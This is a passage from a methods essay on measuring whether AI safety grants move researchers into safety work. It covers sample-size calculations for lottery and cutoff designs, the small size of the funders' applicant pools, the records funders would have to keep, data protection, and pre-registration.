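Many funders would rather know how many people end up in safety work. If a share p₀ of losers and p₁ of winners do so, and half of the applicants win, the number needed in the draw is

N = 2 × 2.80² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

A rise from 50% to 70% takes about 180 applicants, while a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 770.

Earlier studies of whether people keep applying for grants give some idea of how large a difference to expect. A lottery would need about 210 people to detect a difference as large as the one in the Dutch Veni competition (59% versus 40%), and about 1,400 to detect the one across the six funders (36% versus 29%).

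The number of applicants a study needs depends on the smallest effect that would justify the grants. A fund that spends $100,000 per grant and would pay up to $500,000 for each researcher it moves into safety needs an effect of at least 20 percentage points, so it could plan for 180 applicants. If it would pay up to $1 million, an effect of 10 points would be enough, and it would need 770 applicants to detect it. But an estimate of 20 points from 180 applicants would have a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34, so the study could show that the grants had an effect without showing whether they were worth the money.

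### Why a cutoff study needs more

In a lottery, winning doesn't depend on an applicant's score. In a cutoff study, everyone with a grant has a higher score than everyone without one, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the grant and how much from whatever the score measures.

With D again 1 for a funded applicant and 0 for anyone else, let ρ be the correlation between D and the score. The variance of D is P(1 − P). A straight line through the scores predicts a share ρ² of that variance, and only the rest can reveal what the grant did. In a regression of the outcome on both D and the score, the variance of the estimated effect is therefore

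σ² / [N × P(1 − P) × (1 − ρ²)]

where σ² now stands for the variation in outcomes that the score leaves unexplained. A lottery analysed with the same regression has ρ = 0 and the same formula without the last factor. To match its precision, the cutoff study needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many applicants.

It is easy to calculate ρ² when scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the cutoff is 0. The score then has a variance of 1/3, D has a variance of 1/4, and their covariance is also 1/4:

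ρ² = (1/4)² / (1/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

The factor is 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. If the scores follow a normal distribution instead, with the cutoff at the mean, ρ² is about 0.637 and the factor is 2.75. MDRC points out that ranks without ties are evenly spread, so the factor is 4 for an analyst who has only the ranks. The factor is smaller for normally distributed scores because they include some applicants far from the cutoff, who help to estimate the slope of the line. These applicants help only if the line stays straight that far out.

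Most safety funds reject far more people than they accept, and a selective cutoff requires more applicants than one in the middle. According to IES's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the US Department of Education, when 10% of normally distributed scores lie above the cutoff, a regression discontinuity study needs only 1.52 times as many applicants as a lottery in which 10% win. But that lottery needs 2.8 times as many applicants as one in which half win, so the regression discontinuity study needs 4.2 times as many as a lottery in which half win.

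These factors all assume that one straight line describes the relationship between scores and outcomes across all applicants, so IES considers them a likely lower bound. Fitting a separate straight line on each side of the cutoff doesn't raise the factor when the cutoff is in the middle, but MDRC calculates that allowing a curve on each side raises it to 5 for normally distributed scores and 9 for evenly spread ones.

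Analysts now usually avoid fitting curves by keeping only applicants whose scores fall within a set distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth, but this requires even more applicants. Scores inside this narrow band are spread roughly evenly, so the factor of 4 applies to the applicants in the band, and those outside it add nothing to the estimate. If half of all applicants fall inside, the study needs about 8 times as many applicants as a lottery, and if a quarter do, about 16 times. Using data from four published education studies, Mathematica's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* found that a cutoff study needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial, mainly because of the bandwidth.

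An evaluator who has a fund's past scores can calculate the power of a cutoff study with *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026), a free software package, instead of relying on such rules of thumb.

### What crossover funding costs

These numbers hold only if every winner gets a grant and no loser does. If winning raises the chance of having money by only 60 percentage points, because some winners decline and some losers find another funder, then an effect of 0.4 standard deviations produces a difference of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 standard deviations between all winners and all losers. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so the study needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many people.

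| Applicants needed to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations | Everyone follows the decision | Winning raises the chance of funding by 60 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery, half win | 196 | 544 |
| Cutoff at the middle, normal scores, straight line | 540 | 1,500 |
| Cutoff at the middle, evenly spread scores, straight line | 780 | 2,200 |
| The same, with half of the applicants inside the bandwidth | 1,570 | 4,400 |

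David McKenzie, an economist, describes his surprise at these numbers in the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*. In his example, a trial with 264 participants has as much power as a fuzzy cutoff study with 6,568. He used the same jump of 0.6 and a bandwidth factor of 9, and 9/0.36 is 25. (His figures are higher than those in the table partly because they correspond to 90% power instead of 80%.)

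The rule assumes that the grant would affect everyone equally, or at least that its effect is unrelated to who ends up funded. McKenzie's World Bank paper *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives an example in which half of the people offered a programme accept it. Power falls from 99.7% to 64.7% if acceptance is unrelated to benefit, but only to 90.4% if those who accept are exactly those who gain most. With safety grants, people who have no other funder may benefit most from the grant, in which case the study would lose less power than the rule predicts. But if other funders support the ablest of the applicants who narrowly miss a grant, and those applicants would do the most with the money, the study loses more power than the rule predicts. McKenzie still recommends using the rule for planning.

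The lottery also needs more applicants if the evaluator loses track of some of them. Losing a fifth raises the number needed from 544 to 680, and that is enough only if the missing people resemble the rest.

### How large are the safety pools?

Very few single rounds come close to these numbers. The Alignment Project had 101 finalists and funded 60. If it had chosen those 60 by lottery, the minimum detectable effect would have been 0.57 standard deviations before accounting for any crossover. A study at the shortlist cutoff could include more people, perhaps the 100 or so who made the shortlist and the 100 who came closest to making it. With fitted lines, the minimum detectable effect of being shortlisted would be about 0.79 standard deviations.

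The AI Safety Fund made 11 awards in its latest round, so a comparison with rejected applicants, however many there were, could not detect an effect smaller than 0.84 standard deviations. For a training programme like ARENA, an evaluator might compare a cohort of 30 with the 30 applicants who ranked just below the cutoff. The smallest detectable effect would be 0.72 standard deviations if admission near the cutoff were as good as random, and 1.45 if the evaluator instead fitted lines to the outcomes on each side of it. An effect of 0.72 would mean raising the share of people who enter safety work from 32% to about 68%, and hardly any programme could be expected to do that.

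The Long-Term Future Fund had a better chance in 2023, when it was receiving about 90 applications a month. If a quarter of these were close enough to the bar to enter a draw, and the fund could fund half of them, about 270 people a year would take part. Two years of draws would provide roughly the 544 applicants needed to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, given a 60-percentage-point difference in funding rates between winners and losers. But the fund would have to keep its bar and its way of rating applications fairly stable for two years, which it did not do in 2022 and 2023.

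A study of one round of the British Academy's small grants, with 244 winners among roughly 770 people in the draw, could detect an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, and a study of four such rounds could detect 0.11. No AI safety funder has a comparable draw.

### Getting more out of a small pool

The easiest way to reduce the number of applicants needed is to adjust for what they worked on before they applied. If their earlier research direction predicts a share R² of the variation in their later direction, the study needs only (1 − R²) times as many people. With an R² of 0.5, the lottery needs 272 applicants instead of 544, and the cutoff study needs 750–1,100 instead of 1,500–2,200. In one of the cutoff designs that IES examined, raising R² from 0 to 0.7 cut the number of schools needed from 39 to 12. IES concludes that the feasibility of such studies depends on having this kind of data.

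How much a safety fund would gain depends on whom it supports. Among established researchers, some of whom have worked on safety for years, past papers probably predict later ones well. Newcomers are often the people whose direction a funder most wants to change, but if no applicant has written a safety paper, the earlier safety share is zero for everyone and predicts nothing.

A study can include more applicants by pooling rounds and funders. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, designed a hypothetical trial at a British health research programme to test whether a lottery or a committee picks better projects. The trial would need 264 funded projects to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power. At a success rate of 20%, this means 1,320 applications, which would take a large funder 7.3 years to collect.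 Final results would arrive in about year 17. Stafford and colleagues conclude that funders would have to run such a trial together.

Measuring the effect of a grant requires fewer applications than comparing two ways of choosing grants, because the study also uses data from unsuccessful applicants. With the same programme, effect size and power, comparing lottery winners with losers would require about 410 applications, or a little over two years' worth.

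Pooling helps less in a field where the same people apply to several funds. If 300 people each apply to three safety funds, the combined files hold 900 applications but only 300 careers. Pooling also averages over grants that may work very differently, such as a student stipend and a professor's laboratory grant. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the effects of two types of grant takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.4, if half of the applicants belong to each group. In the lottery with crossover, that is nearly 2,200 people. IES warns that cutoff studies usually have enough power for an overall effect but not for subgroups.

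Counting papers instead of people doesn't solve the problem, because papers by the same person resemble one another. If each person writes m papers and the correlation between them is r, the study needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many papers as it would if they were independent. If 200 applicants write ten papers each and the correlation is 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 2,000 papers contain about as much information as 360 independent ones. The same formula applies when a funder draws lots among teams or invites whole departments. In an example from J-PAL, assigning people in groups of 50 roughly quadruples the required sample, even with a correlation of only 0.07 within groups.

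Evaluators can also follow the same people for several years and average the results. For someone who writes two papers a year, the share on safety can only be 0%, 50% or 100% in any year, and much of the variation between years is luck. If the yearly shares have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four years cuts the required sample by about 37%. If the correlation is 0.8, as it may be for people who rarely change topic, the reduction is only 15%. And if the effect fades, as Myers found for NIH grants after four to five years, including later years shrinks the measured effect as well as the noise.

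Classifying people's work more accurately may help as much as recruiting more people. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) estimates that doubling the sample of every randomised trial in a set of economics studies would have raised their average power by only 7.2 percentage points, and recommends improving measurement as an alternative. With the error rates from the earlier labelling example, a true rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people doing safety work would be measured as a rise from 45% to 52%, so the lottery would need about 1,590 people instead of 770. Checking each person's work more carefully would probably cost less than finding 800 more applicants.

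A Bayesian estimate makes use of a small study without asking whether the result is significant. The evaluator starts with a prior, a range of plausible effects based on earlier evidence, and combines it with the data, giving each a weight of one divided by its squared uncertainty. Imagine a funder who expects an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, give or take 0.2, and runs a lottery with 60 people that yields an estimate of 0.5. The lottery's standard error is 0.26, so the prior gets a weight of 25 and the data a weight of 15:

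(25 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.5) / (25 + 15) = 0.25

The new uncertainty is 0.16, which implies a 94% chance that the grants have some positive effect. This is more useful than "not significant" to a funder who has to decide anyway. But more than half of the estimate comes from the prior. A colleague who started with an expectation of 0.4 and the same uncertainty would end at 0.44, so the study would shrink the gap between the two estimates only from 0.3 to 0.19. With a pool this small, the evaluator should show how the result changes under different priors.

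### Reading a result from a small study

A lottery with 60 people would detect a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations only about 34% of the time. An estimate of 0.1 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.6, which includes both serious harm and a larger benefit than most funders would expect. J-PAL warns that people may use such a null result to justify ending a programme, and advises postponing a study that remains underpowered after every feasible change to its design.

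That advice is too strict for a study of past decisions, which costs little and puts nobody at a disadvantage. This holds as long as the evaluator publishes the whole interval and other studies can add to the evidence. The advice makes more sense for an expensive new trial.

To argue that a grant has little effect, an evaluator needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect worth paying for. If the smallest such effect is 0.2 standard deviations and the true effect is zero, a lottery needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of excluding an effect that large. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 with the same probability would take the same number of people.

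Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect. With 60 people, an estimate has to reach about 0.51 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant positive estimate is at least two and a half times too large, and the average one is about 0.63, more than three times the true effect. About one significant result in 40 would even have the wrong sign. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* (2019) describes the resulting pattern as well documented: among studies of the same true effect, the smaller ones report larger estimates.

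Low statistical power is common in the fields that AI safety would borrow from. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) found average power of 24% to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, the size most often found in social science, with no sign of improvement over six decades. Published cutoff studies seem no better. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science, and only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of that size.

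If ten safety programmes each ran a small study and only those with significant results published them, the field would conclude that its grants work much better than they do. Pooling all ten results avoids this bias, but the programmes would have to commit to publishing before they knew their results.

### When a few people matter most

Every calculation so far depends on how much applicants differ, and on some outcomes they differ a great deal. In the earlier example of 60 people, one person's career is worth as much as the other 59 together. If each ordinary career counts as 1 and the exceptional one as 59, the average is just under 2 and the standard deviation is 7.4. A programme that raised the average by 20% would have an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and an even lottery would need about 11,000 people to detect it. In McKenzie's example, where the standard deviation is half the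 average, the same 20% rise is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and 196 people are enough.

The formula is also unreliable for such outcomes at realistic sample sizes. It assumes that chance differences between groups follow a bell curve, and they don't when a single star can decide the result. J-PAL suggests simulation for small samples where the usual assumptions may fail. The evaluator invents a data set that resembles the real applicants, adds an effect of known size, runs the planned analysis and repeats this a thousand times or more. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result.

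An evaluator can reduce the variance by choosing an outcome that no single person can dominate, such as whether someone works on safety at all, or by capping the number of papers or citations that count for one person. The study then estimates what the grant does for a typical applicant. It would miss most of the benefit of a programme that did little for 59 people and doubled the achievements of the 60th. No safety funder has a large enough pool of applicants to measure that benefit directly, so evaluators will have to estimate it from detailed evidence about the few people concerned.

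## What records would a funder have to keep?

Most safety funds would have to combine several rounds to get enough applicants for a study, so they need to record the same facts about every applicant in every round. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues point out in *Research funder's handbook* that a funder can often run a cutoff study on past decisions, but that planning ahead lets it collect the right data from the start.

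The table below lists the minimum records a funder would have to keep. Its middle column shows one row from an imaginary fund's spreadsheet. The fund had 140 applicants for 20 grants of $100,000 each. It funded the 12 applicants who scored 80 or more and allocated the other eight grants by lottery among the 20 who scored between 70 and 79.

| Record | Invented entry | What fails without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
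| Person | Code P-0417, linked to a permanent researcher number in a separate file | Evaluators lose people who change name or employer, and count repeat applicants twice |
| Amount and dates | $100,000 for 12 months from September 2027 | Nobody can separate large grants from small ones, or work during the grant from work after it |
| Each reviewer's first score | Reviewer 3: 68; reviewer 8: 81; reviewer 11: 73 | The only scores left are those the panel may have adjusted |
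| Final score and rank | 76; 19th of 140 | Evaluators can't tell how closely the decisions followed the scores |
| Budget and line | $2 million, fixed on 1 March before scoring; draw from 70, certain funding from 80 | The fund may have moved the line to reach a particular applicant |
| Draw | 20 in the pool, 8 grants, 40% chance; seed 48213; lost | Nobody can weight applicants by their odds or check the draw |
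| Decision, and reason for any departure from the order | Rejected on 14 June 2027; no departure | Withdrawals look like staff overruling the scores |
| Other funding sought and won | Applied to two other funds; one gave $60,000 in October 2027 | Someone with a grant from elsewhere counts as unfunded |
| Publications before applying | Six papers in three years, one on safety | Evaluators can't check that the groups started out alike, and need a larger sample |

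### Details that are easy to lose

Names are unreliable for finding people again. ORCID, a free registry, gives each researcher a 16-digit number that stays the same when they marry, move or change field. DORA's *A Practical Guide to Implementing RRA at Research Funding Organizations* (2026) lists ORCID as a resource for funders. Students and engineers who have never published may not have one of these numbers, but a fund can ask them to register when they apply.

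In the study of six funders, analysts searched a publication database for applicants by name and affiliation, and found 97% of the funded applicants and 95% of the unfunded ones. The gap could be wider among newcomers to AI safety. Suppose half of winners and half of losers go on to do safety work, but an evaluator can trace 95% of winners and only 80% of losers. If the evaluator counts untraced applicants as having left the field, 47.5% of winners and 40% of losers will seem to work on safety, and a grant that did nothing will appear to have an effect of 7.5 percentage points.

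The fund should also save each round's scoring guide, because a score is hard to interpret without its scale. The Austrian fund FWF gives its best applications a 1, while the Wellcome Trust gives its best a 5. Luxembourg's research fund cut the maximum score in one programme from as much as 80 to 20, and later to 16. Old scores may also be missing. Wellcome could supply applications from 2007 for the six-funder study, but scores only from 2012.

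If a funder records a dated reason each time it departs from the ranking, an evaluator can sometimes show that the cutoff was followed even when the awards suggest otherwise. Suppose a fund has ten grants to give and the applicant ranked 7th withdraws before the decision, so the fund pays those ranked 1 to 6 and 8 to 11. An evaluator who saw only the awards would put the cutoff after the 10th applicant and find two exceptions, the unfunded 7th and the funded 11th. A note of the withdrawal would let the evaluator drop the 7th applicant from the ranking, which removes both exceptions. But if the 7th applicant had turned down an offer, both exceptions would be genuine, and the evaluator would have to use a fuzzy design.

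For a draw, the fund should record the seed, the software and its version, and the list of applications in its original order, so that anyone can repeat the draw and get the same winners. The seed is the starting number from which a computer calculates the series of numbers it uses to draw lots. The version matters because software can change how it samples, as R, a widely used statistics program, did in 2019.

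The fund should fix the list of applicants before it has a random seed, and staff should not choose the seed, because they might try several until a favourite won. The fund could announce, for example, that it will take the seed from the national lottery's winning numbers on a certain date.

Funders have often run lotteries with methods that nobody can repeat. According to Bendiscioli and colleagues, the Health Research Council of New Zealand used Excel's RAND function, which produces new numbers whenever someone edits the sheet. The Volkswagen Foundation used a bingo set, and the Swiss National Science Foundation drew slips of paper from a bowl. Bendiscioli and colleagues suggest filming a physical draw in case anyone complains, and saving a list of the funded projects after a computer draw. An evaluator would also need to know which applicants lost and each applicant's odds of winning.

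The fund should save a copy of each applicant's publication record on the day they apply. If an evaluator looks it up years later, the grant may already have affected it. The six-funder study's database could supply only citation totals up to the day of collection, so its measure of applicants' earlier impact includes citations that came in after the funding decision.

### Following everyone who applied

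A fund usually hears from its grantees and loses touch with the people it rejected. To compare them fairly, it has to try equally hard to find both groups at the same times after the decision, such as 18 months, three years and five years. It should count from the decision because rejected applicants have no grant period. If a grant lasts two years, the fund is still paying the recipient at 18 months, so that check can't show what the recipient would choose to work on without the money. The five-year check matters because the change Myers found among NIH applicants had faded after four to five years.

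The evaluator should start with public sources, which include papers, preprints, posts on technical forums such as the Alignment Forum, and employers' staff pages. Work found only in grantees' progress reports shouldn't be added, because rejected applicants don't write them. Like the readers who classify papers, the person doing the searches should not know who won a grant.

Relying on a survey could even make ineffective grants look harmful. Imagine 100 winners and 100 losers, with 50 of each working on safety, so that the grants had no effect. Four in five winners reply, whether or not they work on safety. Among the losers, 30 of the 50 who work on safety reply, but only 10 of the 50 who left. Of those who reply, 50% of winners and 75% of losers work on safety, so the fund might conclude that its grants drive people out of the field.

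Public sources miss people too, especially those who work inside companies or keep little about themselves online. The evaluator should record them as "not found" and show how much they could change the result:

| Out of 100 people in each group | Winners | Losers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found, working on safety | 60 | 45 |
| Found, doing something else | 30 | 35 |
| Not found | 10 | 20 |

Among those found, 67% of winners and 56% of losers work on safety, a gap of about 10 percentage points. But the true gap could be as low as −5 points, if all the missing losers and none of the missing winners work on safety, or as high as 25 in the opposite case. A one-question survey sent only to the missing people would narrow this range cheaply. The fund could pay them to answer, as long as it offered winners and losers the same amount.

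Evaluators can combine studies more easily if funders agree on a few outcomes to measure. Medical researchers call such a list a core outcome set. The COMET Initiative's *About COMET* describes it as the minimum that all trials of a condition should measure and report, which leaves researchers free to measure more. RoRI's *AFIRE*, a programme that helps funders run experiments, is working on a core outcome set for partial randomisation. Safety funders could start by recording whether each applicant works on safety full-time and how many safety and capabilities papers they have written since the funding decision.

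### Consent and old scores

The fund should tell applicants about the study before they apply. The notice can be short: "Whether or not we fund you, we will use your application, its scores and public information about your later work to study whether our grants make a difference." It should also say who will see the data and how long the fund will keep them. A fund that promises to delete rejected applications after a year will lose its comparison group.

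Consent has drawbacks as a legal basis, though asking for it seems the most respectful approach. Under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people must give consent freely and can withdraw it at any time. An applicant may doubt that refusing is safe when the fund is about to judge their proposal. Refusals can also bias the results. If a fund asks only after its decisions, rejected applicants may refuse more often than winners. Asking everyone at the application stage avoids that, because nobody yet knows who will win.

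A private fund can instead rely on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests. It has to write down why the study is worth doing, why the study needs personal data and why applicants' interests don't outweigh the fund's. Applicants can object, so the application form should tell them how. The rules can also apply to an American foundation that invites applications from people in the UK or the EU.

Old scores are harder to use because the fund collected them to choose grantees. Both versions of the GDPR generally allow an organisation to reuse personal data for scientific research if it has safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A planned, published study is more likely to count as research than an internal review. The fund still needs a legal basis, and if it originally relied on consent, it will usually have to ask for consent again.

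The fund normally has to tell past applicants about the new use as well. A UK act of 2025 exempts research when telling people would take disproportionate effort, but a fund that has everyone's email address could hardly claim that. A single email to all past applicants, with a simple way to opt out, would be fairer anyway. The evaluator should report how many winners and losers opted out.

### Why codes don't hide people in a small field

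Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. FWF gave the six-funder study pseudonymised records of 15,366 applications, along with aggregated citation rates. With so many applications, it is hard to identify any one applicant.

AI safety is a much smaller field. Suppose a file lists the scores of 300 applicants, along with their research topic, country and career stage. Ten topics, eight countries and five career stages give 400 possible combinations, which is more than the number of applicants. Anyone who knows the field could recognise many of the applicants and see their scores. Winners are even easier to identify, because funders often publish the amount and date of each grant.

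Aggregating the data protects people better, but it can remove information a study needs. The six funders shared only totals and averages for each applicant, so the analysts couldn't follow individual publications. To study research direction, someone would have to classify each paper by topic before aggregating the data.

Splitting the work between three people solves much of this problem. The first holds the key and collects each applicant's papers. The second classifies the papers without seeing names or funding decisions. The third receives the codes, scores, decisions and paper counts, and runs the analysis. The third person may still recognise some applicants, so they should sign a confidentiality agreement and publish no figures for very small groups.

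### Government funders and private foundations

A government funder usually relies on its public task as its legal basis, because it can't rely on legitimate interests when it carries out its official functions. It therefore has to show that evaluating grants is part of its job. In the UK, anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act generally protects personal data, but in a small field even an average score could reveal something about one person, so the funder should decide in advance the smallest group it will report on.

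Public funders may also need to check that they are allowed to award money by lot, as Bendiscioli and colleagues advise. Rejected applicants can challenge a public body's decision in court, which is another reason to keep a full record of any draw.

Public funders may be cautious about sharing data. In the *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment* at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, staff score applications to test whether they can predict which ones outside reviewers will reject. UKRI replaces the names of the scorers and funding calls with codes and sends only the scores to the Research on Research Institute, which coordinates the same experiment at several funders. UKRI's legal and information-governance teams reviewed the data-sharing agreement. The scores are enough to compare staff predictions with reviewers' decisions, but a study of the effects of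 grants would also have to link each score to the applicant's later work.

Private foundations have to disclose less. In the United States, they list their grants in public tax returns but don't have to say whom they rejected, and freedom-of-information laws generally don't cover them. An evaluator can therefore get the rejected applications only if the foundation agrees to share them. A foundation that takes evaluation seriously should publicly commit to keeping these records and letting an outsider use them.

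### Fixing the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before anyone sees the outcomes. For a cutoff study, the plan should specify which rounds and applicants are included, which score is the running variable, where the cutoff is, and how the analyst will choose the bandwidth and handle applicants nobody can find. It should also include one main outcome and one main date for measuring it.

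Without a plan, an analyst can easily find an effect that isn't there. Three outcomes, three dates and three bandwidths allow 27 analyses. If the grants did nothing and the 27 results were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. In practice the results would be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

In guidance on clinical trials, Trial Forge (2026) recommends either pre-registering a study or submitting a registered report before collecting data. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Registered reports would suit safety funders well, because they prevent disappointing results from going unpublished.

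Pre-registration is weaker protection when the study covers past decisions. A fund could privately look up its old applicants, see that the result was flattering, and only then register the study. Even a fund that hasn't done this will know how some of its grantees turned out, and that could influence which outcomes it chooses to measure.

An outside analyst should therefore hold the data. The fund would hand over the complete file of applicants and scores before anyone looked up what the applicants did later, and agree in writing that it can't block publication. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a score. This would show that the scores hadn't changed during the study, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

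It makes sense to have safety researchers define the outcomes before the study starts, because some people in the field object that an outsider wouldn't know enough about AI safety to judge what matters. An outsider can still count the results afterwards, which takes much less expertise.

Bendiscioli and colleagues also advise deciding beforehand who will carry out the evaluation, when it will end and whether its results will affect the programme. They suggest a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the experiment has failed and work out why. A safety fund that tried this might realise that its reviewers overwrite their earlier scores after each discussion.

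### Sharing records between funders

Small funds may not have anyone who can run such a study. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024), Albert Bravo-Biosca of the Innovation Growth Lab said that agencies running experiments need access to data infrastructure, evaluation skills and expertise in randomised trials. Several funds could share the cost of these, as well as pooling their applicants.

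Funders would first need a common format. The record in the table above would be enough to start with, but grants with several backers, such as those of the Alignment Project, need more detail because they could appear in several funders' files. The Innovation Research Caucus (2025) dealt with a similar problem in an improved version of Gateway to Research, a public database of British grants. It replaced the single field for the funding organisation with three fields for the funder, the body that delivers the programme and the programme's name, and added standard identifiers for organisations.

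Funds can keep their own scoring systems as long as they record the scale and the funding cutoff. Forcing every panel to use the same scale would be disruptive, and a score of 7 would probably still mean different things at different funds.

To match applicants across pools, each fund could send its list of ORCID numbers to a trusted third party. That organisation would give each person one code for all the funds and pass the coded files to the analyst. Scrambling email addresses with a standard formula would be less secure, since anyone with a list of safety researchers' addresses could scramble those and look for matches. Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes, is building Talent Commons, a shared database of people who opt in. It may help evaluators find some applicants, but people who join could differ from those who don't.

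The funds shouldn't see the matched file while they are still making decisions. A reviewer who knew that two other funds had rejected an applicant might mark the application down. That would be unfair to the applicant, make the funds' decisions more alike, and change the crossover funding that the study is trying to measure.

RoRI's *Funder Data Platform*, which Aarhus University in Denmark manages, is already a working model. It provides a legal framework, a common data format and a secure workspace where analysts can link funders' confidential records to public data on publications. Funders can upload raw data or prepare and anonymise it first, and they decide which analysts see which parts. RoRI has also published a study of gender differences that covers over 70,000 applications to 43 programmes at eight funders, so pooling confidential records on this scale is possible.

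The platform mainly serves RoRI's members and partners, though other researchers can ask for access. Preparing the data locally would probably suit safety funders best, because their applicants are easy to recognise. But RoRI has committed to running the platform only until the end of 2027. A round decided that year would have its five-year follow-up in 2032, so funders would have to keep their own copies of the data and agree now on who would finish the work.
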